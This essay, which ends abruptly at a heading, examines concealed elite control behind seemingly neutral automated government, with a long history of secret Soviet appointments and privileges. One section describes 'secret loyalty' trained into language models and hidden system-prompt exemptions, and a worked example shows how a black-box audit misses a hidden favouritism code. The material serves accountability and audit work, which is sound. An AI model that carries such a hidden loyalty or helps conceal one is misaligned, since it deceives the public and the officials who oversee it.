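# Concealed Elite Control Behind Apparently Neutral Automated Government

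## What concealed control means and where it can enter an automated system

Concealed control is an arrangement in which a small group sets the aims of a procedure or the exceptions to it, officials present the procedure as impartial, and nobody discloses the group's part in it. This can happen without computers, as when a housing committee scores families on need but its chairman keeps a private list of people to house regardless of their scores. When software does the scoring, more of the procedure happens where neither applicants nor most officials can see it, and anyone who asks about an odd result may hear only that the system produced it.

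Governments already use such software widely. Of the 36 countries in the OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), 35 use artificial intelligence (AI), meaning software that classifies, predicts, writes or plans, somewhere in the state, and 27 use it in public services. The OECD's members are mostly rich democracies, and Germany and the United States did not take part in the survey. For the United States, Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in 2025. Agencies classed 445 of them as high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is the main basis for a decision or action. The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of its government sectors and services within two years to AI that acts on its own, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, and Albania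 has given an AI system the title of minister. Much of the rest is routine, and nearly 60% of the American uses whose status Brookings could establish were still pilots or at an earlier stage.

### What does not count

Bad government often involves no concealed control, because errors can cause harm without benefiting anyone. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare overpayments automatically and wrongly sent thousands of people debt notices. It ended in a settlement of AU$1.8 billion, according to Eduardo Albrecht's *Political Machines* (Global Observatory, 2025). The harm was enormous, but nothing in that account suggests that a hidden group had set the calculation to its own advantage.

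Unintended bias is harder to distinguish from concealed control, because it also produces winners and losers. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, imagines a city whose software sends police patrols to districts with many recorded incidents. The extra patrols record more incidents, and the new figures then justify still more patrols. Some districts do badly year after year while the software works as designed, even though nobody chose those districts in order to favour others. The pattern of outcomes alone is often not enough to distinguish this from a deliberate scheme.

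Open rule by an elite does not meet the definition either, because the public knows about it. The Emirati announcement names the sheikh who will oversee the change to AI and the minister who chairs the task force. Citizens may object to both men, but not because their roles were secret. Similarly, two tools at an American agency for children and families openly serve a partisan aim. They pick out grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes, and FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* found both in the government's public inventory.

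Real cases can fall between open and concealed control. In *AI in Government*, an opinion essay on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders complain that for months nobody could tell who was in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk informally led. They also describe the backers of the team's plans for AI as "explicitly ideological". So the broad aim was public but the chain of command was unclear, which is partial concealment at most.

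Control can be open even when the names of the people it benefits are secret, as long as the public is told that an exception exists and who decides on it. For example, a city might hold back some flats for people fleeing violent partners and refuse to say who lives in them. This control is not concealed if the published rules provide for the reserve and name the office that runs it.

### Where somebody decides

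People make many decisions in an automated administration, most of them before any citizen applies for anything. Santoro argues that discretion has moved "upstream", into the choice of goals, data and trade-offs, while the official who reviews results at the end sees little of what shaped them. Together these choices make up the system's objective, meaning what its makers or operators build it or tell it to achieve, including its targets, weights and thresholds. The table follows the decisions through an imaginary city housing office.

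| Point of decision | In the housing office | What an outsider normally sees |
|---|---|---|
| Legal target | The council votes to house those in greatest need | The full text, and often the debate |
| Measure | Staff decide that need means overcrowding, illness and years of waiting | The factors they chose, rarely the ones they rejected |
| Weights and thresholds | Staff give illness 20 points and put the cut-off at 70 | Sometimes the whole scale, often only one's own score |
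| Training data | A contractor picks ten years of old decisions for the software to learn from | Usually nothing |
| Written instructions | Someone drafts the text that governs how a chat assistant treats applicants | The assistant's answers |
| Exemption list | Someone enters people to whom the ranking will not apply | Nothing; those on the list may not know of it either |
| Manual override | An official changes a result by hand | A result that looks like any other |
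| Appointments | A deputy mayor picks the contractor, the data team and the auditor | Job titles, perhaps a contract |

The choice of measure deserves more suspicion than it usually gets, because what officials count can change while the wording of the law stays the same. Houston's school district wanted to dismiss its least effective teachers, and it ranked them using a commercial score based on pupils' test results. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, object that how much pupils improve is different from how much a given teacher contributed to that improvement. The teachers could not check their scores, because the method was a trade secret. The district also refused to correct individual scores, because doing so meant paying to rerun the analysis for everybody and might change every other teacher's result. A court agreed that this violated the teachers'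 right to due process. The case is instructive even if nobody rigged the score, because the teachers would have been no better able to detect rigging than an ordinary error.

Training data can carry past favouritism forward without any new instruction. If officials housed their friends quickly, and most of those friends worked for one ministry, software trained on the old files may treat working there as a sign of a deserving applicant. An exemption list is a cruder method. Rubel and colleagues mention in passing that the ride-hailing company Uber used a tool called Greyball to secretly shut out people the company took to be government investigators, while everyone else continued to use the ordinary app.

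Whoever controls appointments can influence all the other points at once. By picking the people who choose the data and write the instructions, they may never need to give an improper order. The Soviet Communist Party used its confidential list of posts, the nomenklatura, in this way. Today, outside firms often build government systems. Most entries in the American inventory for 2025 omit details about who developed the system, but among those that include them, Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the systems in full use.

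Even a determined outsider could learn only part of this from public records. In the OECD survey, 11 of 36 countries had a formal standard for transparency about algorithms, and 6 had an open register of them. American agencies must publish more than most, but Brookings found that over 85% of the high-impact systems in use lacked some of the required information about risks. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An agency can also take a system out of the high-impact class by arguing that AI was not the "principal basis" of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's rules, told FedScoop that this wording may give a loophole to officials who do not want their system covered. With gaps like these, a lack of public evidence does little to show that no one is hiding a favoured group, though the gaps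 are not themselves evidence that anyone is.

### How a language model is trained and instructed

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, contains billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one, unlike the dozen or so that a points formula might contain. Its developers start with random values and run the program over an enormous body of text. At each step the program predicts the next fragment of a word, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve that prediction. After enough of these steps, the model can plausibly continue almost any text. The developers then choose material for further training, such as examples of good answers, ratings of competing answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. This later training shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do and whose instructions it follows.

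Engineers also call the numbers in a language model weights. A reader can tell what a weight in a points formula means (illness counts for 20 points), but not what a single weight in a language model means.

When an agency deploys a finished model, the agency or its contractor writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software places ahead of every user's message and that users normally do not see. The prompt might require the model to be polite and apply the current year's rules. It might also contain a line that sends anyone with a certain reference number to a special desk. Someone can add or delete that line in a minute without changing the model itself, so an inspector needs a record of old versions to find out what the prompt contained last March.

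A system can also be trained to favour someone, in which case no line of code will reveal it. Researchers use the term "secret loyalty" for a model's undisclosed, deliberately instilled disposition to advance a particular person's or group's interests. An outside developer could attempt this, but so could someone inside government. Some governments run models with publicly downloadable weights, and the OECD lists room for customisation among their attractions, so the last round of training may take place inside a ministry.

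Newer systems also leave fewer steps for a clerk to see. The OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government explains in *Governing with agentic AI* (2026) that a person sets the goal and boundaries for an agentic system, which then plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. That person therefore decides much of what the system does in a few sentences.

### A thousand flats

Suppose the housing office has 1,000 empty flats and 20,000 applicants. It publishes its points formula and announces that the computer ranks everyone by it. Inside the system, a code that appears in no public document marks 500 applicants, mostly relatives and allies of a few senior officials. The computer sets aside 400 flats for these 500. The other 19,500 applicants compete on points for the remaining 600 flats. About 3% of them succeed, compared with 80% of those with the code.

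An ordinary applicant would almost certainly not notice the code. Without it, the average chance of success would have been 1,000 in 20,000, or 5%. The code lowers each ordinary applicant's chance by about two percentage points, and those who are turned down would have expected that anyway.

The council, responding to rumours, hires an expert to test the formula. She invents several thousand applicants, varies their health, income and years of waiting, and compares each score with the published rule. Every score is correct, and she finds no bias when she varies sex and surname. But none of her invented applicants carries the code, so the part of the program that responds to it never runs. Her test is a black-box audit, which judges a system only by its answers. A white-box audit, with access to the program's internals or its training data, might find the code, provided the office hands over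 the real program and everything attached to it.

An outcome audit starts from the other end and compares who actually received flats with what the published rule predicts. The expert takes the list of 1,000 new tenants, works out their points and checks them against the cut-off. If none of the 500 had enough points to qualify, she finds 600 allocations that the rule explains and 400 that it does not. (If the 500 were as needy as everybody else, about 25 would have qualified anyway, and the unexplained cases fall to roughly 375.)

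That is a striking anomaly, but it does not yet establish concealed control. An emergency scheme that someone forgot to publish could leave the same trace, as could a botched data transfer or a clerk who takes bribes. The expert still has to learn what the 400 have in common, who created the code and who knew about it. She also needs the complete list of tenants, because the office would pass her check if it gave her only the 600.

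Instead of using a code, a cleverer group would persuade the council to publish a rule that gives heavy points for ten years' service in "essential administration", a neutral-sounding category that covers the group's own people. The system then allocates every flat exactly as the published rule requires, so the outcome audit finds nothing. The group now controls the aims rather than the exceptions. The remaining evidence is in the drafts, messages and minutes that record how the category got into the rule.

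### Who answers for a delegated decision

Social scientists study arrangements like the housing office's using principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work, may have different goals, and is hard to monitor. *Loyal Agents* (2026) credits the theory to 1970s papers by Jensen and Meckling and by Holmström, and cites newer work on AI agents that answer to developers, deployers and users at once.

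Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examine the standard assumptions of principal-agent theory and conclude that the theory, though about people, also fits software with some adjustments. Officials cannot observe how the software reaches a decision, so they must judge it by its results. The software has no self-interest and does not shirk, but poor data or a badly specified goal can make its output differ from what the officials wanted. Wuttke and colleagues expect three problems: officials cannot assess the decisions, they lose the staff who could do the work without the software, and citizens have no clear way to contest the result. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) adds that ordinary monitoring may not work for agents that operate at unprecedented speed and scale.

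Concealed control violates the standard assumption in principal-agent theory that a single, unified principal sets the terms. The council believes it is the principal, and so do the voters behind it, but the actual principal is whoever's interests the system serves. For 400 of the flats, that is the group with the code. The software follows its instructions exactly, whereas the usual concern in the theory is an agent who drifts from them. Making the software more reliable would therefore only serve the hidden group better.

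Responsibility becomes unclear because everyone involved can blame the machine. Rubel and colleagues call this agency laundering, though their main example doesn't involve a computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the authority to do it. To avoid a row, she appoints a committee knowing what it will decide, and afterwards says that the decision was the committee's. On their definition, a person launders her agency when she is morally responsible for something, gives another person or process a causal role in it, and credits that person or process with a quality such as neutrality, which obscures how much of the result was her own doing, so that she fails to account for it properly. This failure to account is essential to the definition. A head who appoints the same committee because she sincerely believes in shared decisions does not launder her agency,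 even if she can guess the outcome, because she only has to account for setting up the committee.

If a ranking program replaces the committee, the housing office fits the definition of laundering. Laundering still differs from concealed control because an official can launder a decision that favours no small group. Officials can also use complexity as an excuse. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that some learning machines behave so unpredictably that no person is responsible for what they do. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether such cases exist, but they observe that claiming to be in one is itself a way to launder. An office may be right that its model is too intricate to explain, and the model may also contain a code.

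Vague instructions make concealed control easier. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people instruct machines on tasks where cheating paid. People were more likely to get the machines to cheat when they didn't have to ask for it explicitly. Anyone using a goal-setting interface faces the same temptation, though the experiment did not study senior officials with a housing list.

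Delegation does not have to conceal who is responsible. When a Wisconsin judge cited a commercial risk score in sentencing Eric Loomis, the state's supreme court let the sentence stand because the judge had given other, independent reasons. It also barred courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues do not consider this laundering, since the judge must still explain the sentence. Although they admit that he might have found his reasons after seeing the score, he is still the person who must answer for them.

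## Soviet records of hidden appointments and privileges

Heinrich Laura became Soviet Estonia's minister of the forest industry on 12 June 1947, by decree of the presidium that acted for the republic's parliament, the Supreme Soviet, between sessions. The constitution gave parliament the power to appoint ministers, but the leaders of the Estonian Communist Party had already picked Laura on 12 April, and the party's Central Committee in Moscow had confirmed him on 10 June. The historian Liivik pieced these dates together from personnel files (*Nomenklatuurisüsteemi funktsioneerimisest aastatel 1944–1953 Eesti NSV valitsusliikmete näitel*, 2015).

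Laura's post was on the party's confidential list, the nomenklatura, so nobody could fill or vacate it without the party's approval. The party kept such lists from the 1920s until the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Historians can now compare many of the party's files with what the state told its citizens to judge how much of the arrangement an outsider could have seen.

### Who held which list

The practice started as a stopgap during the civil war that followed the 1917 revolution, when the party had too few people to run the provinces. Under the party's statute, local members elected their own secretary, but Moscow would send them one and they would promptly elect him. The practice continued after the shortage ended, as Lewin (2003) recounts from the party's archives in *Rebuilding the Soviet nomenklatura 1945-1948*.

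In November 1925 the Central Committee revised its lists of posts, which it never published. Candidates for posts on List No. 1 went through two lower bureaus to the Politburo, the small group of leaders who made the final decision. Appointments to posts on List No. 2 needed only the approval of the Central Committee's personnel department. Another list covered elective offices, such as seats on trade union councils, and special commissions approved the candidates before the vote.

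By 1926 the central lists covered 1,535 posts, 894 of them elective. They extended beyond the ministries to the Supreme Court, the statistical agency, the news agency TASS and the editors of the national newspapers. The party thus had a say in appointing many of the people who might otherwise have exposed it. By 1946 the central list had grown to over 41,000 posts.

Party committees in republics, regions, cities and districts kept their own lists of posts. *Financial Privileges of the Nomenklatura of the Ukrainian SSR in the 1945-1950s* (Krupyna, 2024) reports that party officials in Ukraine chose school heads, chief doctors and shop managers, although on paper the education, health and trade authorities made those appointments. The lists also overlapped. At the start of 1946, 272 of the 1,842 posts on the Estonian central committee's list were also on Moscow's. These included every ministerial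 post, so Moscow could block the appointment of any Estonian minister.

Each list had two parts. For posts on the "main" list, the party committee had to approve every appointment and dismissal. The "accounting" list was looser, but it is unclear by how much. *The Elite and Their Privileges in the Soviet Union* (Liivik, 2020) reports that the employer only had to inform the party. Liivik's earlier study reports that the employer needed the party's consent, which in Estonia came from the secretary for personnel or his deputy. Requiring consent would let the committee block a bad appointment by doing nothing, rather than having to spot it and object.

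### Steering a parliament from outside

Formally, the appointment of an Estonian minister began with a letter from the republic's government to the party. The Estonian party bureau decided on the appointment, and Moscow confirmed the decision. The government sent a draft decree to the presidium of the Supreme Soviet only after that confirmation. The full Supreme Soviet ratified the appointment at a later session.

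Some of this paperwork was for show. The letter proposing Leonti Georg as minister of light industry is dated 17 March 1950, four days after the party decision it was supposed to prompt. The law required the presidium to decide as a group, but in practice its chairman signed the decree alone, and the minutes then recorded that the members had voted by circular. Someone who saw only the state's files would have found a proposal, a vote and a decree, all in proper form, but no sign of who had made the choice.

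Refusals left even less evidence in the records. In 1948 party members on the island of Hiiumaa "elected" Vladimir Jovlev as their first secretary, and the Estonian bureau approved him. The personnel department in Moscow turned him down, and the bureau had to decide again. Yet Liivik found no case in which Moscow's highest party bodies formally rejected an Estonian decision. Officials usually agreed on names orally beforehand, and the department stopped unwelcome ones before they reached the top. The Hiiumaa case suggests that some scholars are mistaken in concluding from the unbroken run of approvals that Moscow simply ratified what the regions wanted. The same mistake is easy to make about any system that keeps vetoes out of the official record.

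The party's control over appointments was also weaker than its reputation suggests. In June 1946, 5,697 officials, or 14% of the central list, were working without confirmation, some of them for about a year. Lewin reports that a number of ministries made 70–90% of their decisions on listed posts without first asking the Central Committee. Ministries were also giving bonuses, expensive presents and help with building country houses to the local party secretaries who were meant to supervise them. Aleksei Kuznetsov, the Central Committee secretary in charge of personnel, called this a form of bribery that made party officials dependent on the managers. In such places, party officials in practice served the ministries, although the party still controlled the list on paper.

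Moscow tightened the rules in October 1946, and Estonian appointments followed the prescribed order more closely afterwards. Moscow itself did not always follow that order. In 1950 it made Valentin Moskalenko Estonia's minister of state security, and the Estonian bureau never considered his case.

The Communist Party openly ran the Soviet Union. Lenin wrote that the whole Soviet constitution, in law and in fact, rested on the party correcting, appointing and building everything, a passage quoted in *Номенклатурная политика ЦК ВКП(б) в 1939–1948 гг* (2018), a Russian study of the Central Committee's lists. Lewin likewise notes that the party admitted to placing its own members in the most important jobs. To that extent Soviet government was open rule by an elite, but the party concealed which posts it had reserved, which committee decided on each, whom it had refused, and much of what its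 appointees received.

### Closed distribution

Soviet shops were short of almost everything people wanted, so access to goods was often worth more than money. Closed distribution was the system of shops, clinics, housing and rations open only to people in certain posts. Liivik divides the privileges of the time into three kinds: those the law granted, those administrators granted under secret or unwritten rules, and unofficial ones that came with a useful job.

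Privileges with a basis in law could be generous, and citizens might resent them. The state paid "personal pensions" to people it considered especially deserving. In 1956, a pensioner in the highest of three grades received 2,000 roubles, when the average wage was 720. In some periods, Heroes of the Soviet Union and holders of other decorations paid no income tax.

Secret or unwritten rules governed the food parcels. Only about a dozen party and government leaders in Estonia could get them, at a token price. Boris Yeltsin, a former non-voting member of the Politburo who later campaigned against such perks, put the number of recipients in Moscow at about 40,000 in a memoir extract, the Los Angeles Times' *Perspective on the Soviet Union*. That was fewer than one in 200 of the city's roughly nine million inhabitants. The parcels were graded by quantity and quality, and the people at the top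 paid half the normal price. Whole sections of GUM, the department store on Red Square, were closed to the public and served the highest officials, while those a rung or two lower had other special shops.

Yeltsin had a household staff of three cooks, three waitresses, a housemaid, and a gardener with assistants. The most senior leaders had dachas (country houses) by the Moscow River, with tennis courts and bodyguards, and the Kremlin hospital had imported equipment and rooms with chandeliers. Privileges were plainer in the provinces. Tallinn had a "party hospital" for officials, veterans, and favoured scientists and artists, and sometimes their families. Estonia's top officials preferred prewar flats and usually got more space than the housing norms allowed.

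Some officials also received confidential cash payments. In December 1947 Moscow ended free food at officials' dachas, abolished their ration allowances and opened their special shops to everyone. In exchange it gave officials "temporary financial allowances" of two to three times their salaries, which people called pay in an envelope. Krupyna counts about 2,000 recipients in Ukraine, including 22 drivers for the republic's leaders. When Moscow abolished the allowances in January 1957, it raised official salaries so much that party and state officials kept 80–90% of their previous earnings. This did little for equality, but it ended the concealment of that benefit because the money was now ordinary salary.

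Unofficial privileges had little to do with rank. Liivik's list includes shop and restaurant staff, doctors, sailors and housing officials, who could obtain scarce things or decide who else got them. Such dealings were not quite legal, though not always illegal, and they became normal as shortages grew worse.

The privileges of senior Soviet officials were tied to their posts. Yeltsin recalls that even an armchair carried a numbered metal tag because it belonged to the system. Officials who lost their posts could also lose their dachas and their access to the clinic and food supplies, which made these benefits an effective reward for loyalty.

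### What the pay scales left out

Soviet leaders' official pay gave little hint of their privileges. In *Soviet Privileged Class Is Under Fire* (1986), the American columnist Ernest Conine wrote that Politburo members earned not much more than skilled workers. A Soviet spokesman could quote these salaries truthfully and still give a false impression of how well Politburo members lived.

Suppose two people each earn 200 roubles a month. One buys meat in a closed shop at the official price. The other finds the ordinary shop empty, and either pays double on the black market or goes without and is left with money she can't spend. Income statistics would record them as equals. Harrison (2020), in *Soviet and Russian Inequality*, therefore thinks it likely that the Soviet Union distributed consumption more unequally than income, while the opposite is generally true of market economies. Stalin seems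 to have understood this. When he heard of discontent among factory workers in the 1930s, he sent scarce goods to their towns instead of raising their wages, which would only have lengthened the queues.

Nobody has a good estimate of how far the income figures understate the gap. Novokmet, Piketty and Zucman (2017), in *From Soviets to Oligarchs*, estimate that the best-paid 1% received only 4–5% of all income in the Soviet period, or four to five times the average, compared with somewhat under 20% in 1905 and 20–25% in recent decades. They add that privileges such as special shops and holiday resorts may have raised the elite's living standards substantially above this, though probably not to the levels of the rich before or after communism. They make no correction for these privileges because they see no way to quantify the effect. Harrison also suspects that his claim about consumption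 may remain a conjecture for lack of data. In a later book, according to a review on Russia Matters, Piketty argued that Soviet inequality had moved out of money and into privileges rather than disappearing, which may well be right but doesn't show how large the gap was.

Better income surveys might not have helped much. Ukraine had more than 20 million adults around 1950, so the top 1% contained at least 200,000 people, and the 2,000 recipients of envelopes made up at most a hundredth of them. Even if statisticians had counted every envelope, the top 1%'s share of income would hardly have changed. To find a favoured group this small, an investigator needs records of individual payments, much as the auditor of the housing office needed the complete list of tenants.

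A hidden elite also cannot explain all the missing inequality. As far as Harrison can tell, the Soviet figures rest on reported wages, and collective farmers received an uncertain share of the farm's income instead of a wage. The figures therefore omit tens of millions of people, many of them very poor. Including them would raise measured inequality, at least before the 1950s, but the increase would be evidence of rural poverty rather than secret favours.

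### A ruling class?

The best-known accounts of Soviet privilege come from two disillusioned insiders. One was Milovan Djilas, who had been close to the Yugoslav leader Tito before he broke with the system and published *The New Class* in 1957. He charged that communist countries had developed a new feudalism, in which political and managerial leaders formed a ruling class that served itself. His argument covered all communist governments, but he knew only Yugoslavia's from within.

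Michael Voslensky, a historian who had held nomenklatura posts before he defected to West Germany in 1972, published *Nomenklatura* in German in 1980. The CIA's *Summary of Nomenklatura* (1984), written for the agency's director, sets out his argument. Voslensky believed the country belonged to a class of office-holders, which he estimated at about 750,000, or three million people with their families, and that even the party's general secretaries since Khrushchev had merely carried out its will. He describes the hierarchy of appointment lists in detail. Ministers and ambassadors were on the Politburo's list, while deputy ministers and directors of institutes were on that of the Central Committee's Secretariat. To show that politics outweighed ability, he invents a contest for a scientific post in which a party member called Ivan Stupidov beats an Albert Einstein who never joined, but this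 example is not evidence of how often such things happened.

Mervyn Matthews's *Privilege in the Soviet Union* (1978) took a more sociological approach. Matthews had lived in the country for some years, and he combined a study of the elite of the 1970s with a history of privilege in Soviet law since the revolution. The pension figures above are his. He also asked why privilege lasted under an egalitarian ideology. According to Krupyna, his explanation was that many people still wanted to be better off than their neighbours, extra pay for skilled work seemed fair, the party had never wholly rejected differences in food, housing and education, and secrecy helped privilege survive. Novokmet and colleagues call his book the most comprehensive attempt to work out who the Soviet elite were.

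Liivik objects that Djilas and Voslensky turned the nomenklatura into a myth. The list was a tool for controlling appointments, and the people on it ranged from members of the Politburo to minor district officials with few perks. People could also enjoy privileges without a listed post, as top athletes, leading scientists, favoured writers and war veterans did. Factory directors were often better off than party officials. In the 1950s Oleksandr Liashko, a regional party secretary in Ukraine, dreamed of buying a Pobeda car, which cost 16,000 roubles. Petro Shelest, who ran an aircraft plant in Kyiv, bought one out of a year's salary and bonuses.

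Lewin is even harsher about the label "ruling class", which he considers mainly a way of taunting the Soviet Union in its own Marxist vocabulary. He accepts, though, that some version of the term became justified after Stalin. He mainly objects that the picture of a single, tightly controlled class hid the quarrels between the party and the ministries.

These objections do not change the basic mechanism, in which the party secretly reserved posts and gave secret benefits. But Liivik and Lewin argue persuasively that power over appointments and access to good food were separate, though the groups who held them overlapped. An investigator with the secret list of posts would still not have known who shopped in the closed stores, and one who traced the food parcels would have found some recipients who controlled nothing.

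### Keeping it out of print

The authorities kept most documents about the Ukrainian allowances "top secret", and newspapers could not provide the missing information. Matthews found that the state restricted the publication of data on high earnings and banned the words "elite" and "rich" as descriptions of social groups, so even a researcher who had the facts would have struggled to publish them.

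Dull names helped hide these privileges, because a clerk who came across one in a budget would have had little reason to question it. The title of the 1952 resolution that cut the envelopes by 15–33% referred only to "temporary financial allowances". Voslensky recalls that the coupons for the Kremlin canteen entitled the holder to "medical nutrition", in portions big enough to feed a family. Many officials exchanged the coupons for baskets of luxuries.

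The party also kept secrets from its own senior members. Politburo minutes recorded decisions but not the discussion, and couriers carried the minutes to Central Committee members in a dark red envelope. According to Voslensky, the most sensitive decisions went into a "special portfolio", and the minutes gave only the decision's number and the office that had submitted it.

In December 1985 the poet Yevgeny Yevtushenko told a writers' congress that every delegate, himself included, had coupons for special shops in his pocket. Soviet publications omitted that part of his speech. A few months later a senior member of the Central Committee assured the public that party officials had no special shops and stood in line like everybody else. Conine called this nonsense and thought ordinary citizens knew it. People could still suspect that their leaders lived well, but censorship kept them from learning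 the names, amounts and rules they needed to prove it.

Some of the best-informed complaints came from people who worked alongside the recipients. In 1948 a group of junior party officials in Kharkiv discovered the envelopes and protested to the party's control commission in Moscow, bypassing their superiors in Kyiv. Deputy department heads there earned 1,400 roubles, 3,100 less than the heads, for work they considered comparable. At a closed party meeting in Kyiv in 1956, Borys Shcherbyna complained that the recipients paid neither tax nor party dues on their envelopes. Both protests stayed inside the party, but Krupyna believes that criticism like Shcherbyna's helped get the envelopes abolished in 1957.

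### What files and witnesses can prove

Yeltsin gives no source for his figure of 40,000, and he had a political interest in making the privileges look bad. Voslensky could describe the coupons from experience, but he could not tell from his own career how many people held listed posts nationwide. Estimates range from Conine's figure of perhaps a million people to the several million later proposed by two Russian scholars, which Lewin says their own data do not support. The witnesses are more convincing on how the system worked. Yeltsin and Voslensky independently describe the Kremlin food privilege, and Liivik describes its small Estonian branch.

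The archives are far better for dates, amounts and the size of the lists. Without them, nobody could show that the party had chosen Laura two months before the presidium appointed him. But Russian archives restrict access to personal files, and Liivik estimates that the Estonian files contain the basic details of only about half of Moscow's decisions on Estonian ministers.

Records never meant for the public can also contain false claims, so secrecy alone doesn't make them reliable. The minutes of a closed meeting of personnel officials in 1946 record Kuznetsov saying that criminal mismanagement in the aircraft industry had killed many pilots during the war. He evidently believed it, but Lewin notes that the accusations against the minister and his colleagues were bogus.

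The files rarely record conversations. In July 1949 the head of Estonia's government proposed Arnold Raud as his deputy. The republic's party leader wrote "I agree" on the letter, and the second secretary ordered his staff to prepare the papers. The proposal never reached the bureau, and nothing in Raud's file explains why.

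## How hidden privileges came to light, 1977 to 1991

Historians could not read files like Raud's until communist rule ended. By then, people in several Soviet-bloc countries had learned a good deal about what their rulers did in secret. Their sources included strikers, newspapers, a television crew, a censor who left with his office's papers, and a senior politician who turned against his colleagues. Only some of these people had seen the secret rules or benefits. The others said publicly what many citizens already suspected, which could be politically powerful but was much weaker evidence.

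### A censor's papers

Tomasz Strzyżewski, a censor in Kraków, systematically copied his office's guidelines and its reports on the material it had cut. In 1977 he took a ferry to Sweden, supposedly for a holiday, with the copies in plastic bags strapped to his legs. Kirkus Reviews (1984) recounted the trip when an English edition of the documents appeared.

Strzyżewski had trouble finding a publisher. In *The Black Book of Censorship in the Polish People's Republic*, an interview recorded in 2017, Smolar recalls that two outlets turned Strzyżewski away because they suspected a provocation. They were Radio Free Europe, the American-funded station that broadcast to Eastern Europe, and *Kultura*, a leading Polish émigré journal. Their caution was reasonable, since the Polish authorities could have embarrassed either of them by planting forged instructions and then exposing the forgery. Smolar,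 who worked on another émigré journal, *Aneks*, looked at the papers and decided they were genuine.

*Aneks* could have published the papers at once, but its editors chose to smuggle them back to Warsaw so that KOR, an opposition group set up to defend persecuted workers, could publish first and gain authority. KOR's statement reproducing them is dated 18 November 1977, and a copy survives in a Polish state archive as IPN's *Oświadczenie Komitetu Samoobrony Społecznej „KOR” z dnia 18-11-1977 r* (1977). *Aneks* published its own edition in London in 1977 and 1978. Radio Free Europe also obtained the papers, in a folder now catalogued as OSA Archivum's *Czarna Księga Cenzury*.

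The instructions covered small matters as well as large ones. Archiwum Państwowe w Warszawie's *Z księgi zapisów i zaleceń Głównego Urzędu Kontroli Prasy, Publikacji i Widowisk*, a selection from 1974–77, includes a ban on any report of a disaster that killed four miners at the Katowice colliery. Censors also had to remove figures for annual coffee consumption, so that nobody could work out how much coffee Poland was re-exporting. A 1976 rule, which the head office marked for censors' eyes only, forbade any mention of Polish meat sales to the Soviet Union.

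Nobody could have learned as much by studying Polish newspapers. A reader who found nothing in them about meat sales to the Soviet Union could not tell whether Poland sold none or the censors had cut the news. The instruction showed both that the sales took place and that the censors were hiding them, because there was little reason to ban reports of sales that did not happen. Someone who obtained an AI system's hidden instructions would have the same advantage over someone who had only its answers.

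The leak exposed part of the censorship system that could keep officials' privileges out of print. It did not expose closed distribution itself, because the Warsaw selection contains nothing about those privileges. People who dealt with the censors daily had seen the cuts to their own articles but not the rules applied to other people's. According to IPN (2010), even they had not realised how extensive the censorship was, and the book shocked them.

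Researchers could now describe the system in detail. Curry (1980), in *The Media and Intra-Elite Communication in Poland*, combined the Kraków papers with interviews, including some with former censorship office staff. She found that the office had to check every public word, even those on name cards.

The political effects are harder to trace. On 17 September 1978 priests in every Roman Catholic church in Poland read out the *Pastoral Letter from Polish Bishops* (1978), which demanded that the government give up control of the mass media. The leak may have encouraged the bishops, though the Church had its own quarrel with the censors. For most of the communist period only decrees and other low-ranking rules governed censorship. *Uwarunkowania prawne funkcjonowania cenzury w PRL* (Mielczarek, 2010) records that parliament first passed a censorship law on 31 July 1981, under public pressure.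 This was almost four years after KOR's statement, with a mass strike in between.

### Strikers and letter-writers

The strike committee in Gdańsk demanded an end to the privileges of the police, the secret police and the party apparatus in August 1980, shortly before the founding of Solidarity, the trade union that usually gets the credit. The same demand, one of the committee's 21, called for managers to be chosen for their qualifications and not for party membership. The strikers were therefore challenging both the party's control of appointments and its closed distribution of goods. The Global Nonviolent Action Database translates the remedy as equal family subsidies and "abolishing special stores, etc."; Muzeum Życia w PRL's *21 Demands from August 17th 1980* has "special sales" instead of stores.

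The strikers had no secret papers, and their demand about the special shops gives no names or amounts. Its force came from being displayed in public. According to Polish Freedom's *Demands of the striking crews of factory workers*, the strikers wrote the list on plywood panels and hung them above the main gate of the shipyard. Anyone who had privately resented the special shops could now see that a large organised group resented them too.

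The first point of the agreement of 31 August let the strikers' new unions comment publicly on how the state divided up income and social spending (reprinted in NCK's *Strike!*, 2013, the booklet of a Polish historical board game). The unions could also have their own publishing houses and a research centre to study living conditions and print the results. In return, they recognised the party's leading role. The government thus accepted an independent body that could collect facts about who got what, but it imposed martial law in December 1981 and shut Solidarity down.

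Days before the Soviet Communist Party's congress of February 1986, the party's own newspaper, *Pravda*, printed letters complaining about officials' privileges. The most notable came from N. Nikolaev, a party member since 1940, who wrote of "special canteens, special shops and special hospitals". He did not mind high salaries for responsible jobs, but he wanted bosses to queue in ordinary shops, because then the queues might get shorter.

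The leadership's response was muddled. As Conine describes it, the Politburo member Geidar Aliev told a news conference that the elite had no special advantages, then added that whether to abolish them was "still under discussion". Yegor Ligachev, the party's chief ideologist, rebuked *Pravda* by name at the congress, which was almost unheard of. Mikhail Gorbachev, party leader for less than a year, did not mention privileges in his speech. Four days after the congress closed, the official claimed to stand in line like everybody else.

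Nikolaev's letter made an accusation without evidence, and nobody lost a parcel because of it. But it put the existence of the shops into print with *Pravda*'s authority and forced officials into denials that readers could check against their own experience. It also showed how much press critics depended on protection from above. By the spring of 1988, *Pravda* was running a front-page attack on "parasitic" bureaucrats, supposedly written by a senior aviation official. The Los Angeles Times' *Preview of Gorbachev's Theme* interpreted it as a preview of Gorbachev's line at a party conference the following month.

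### Yeltsin and the Soviet commission

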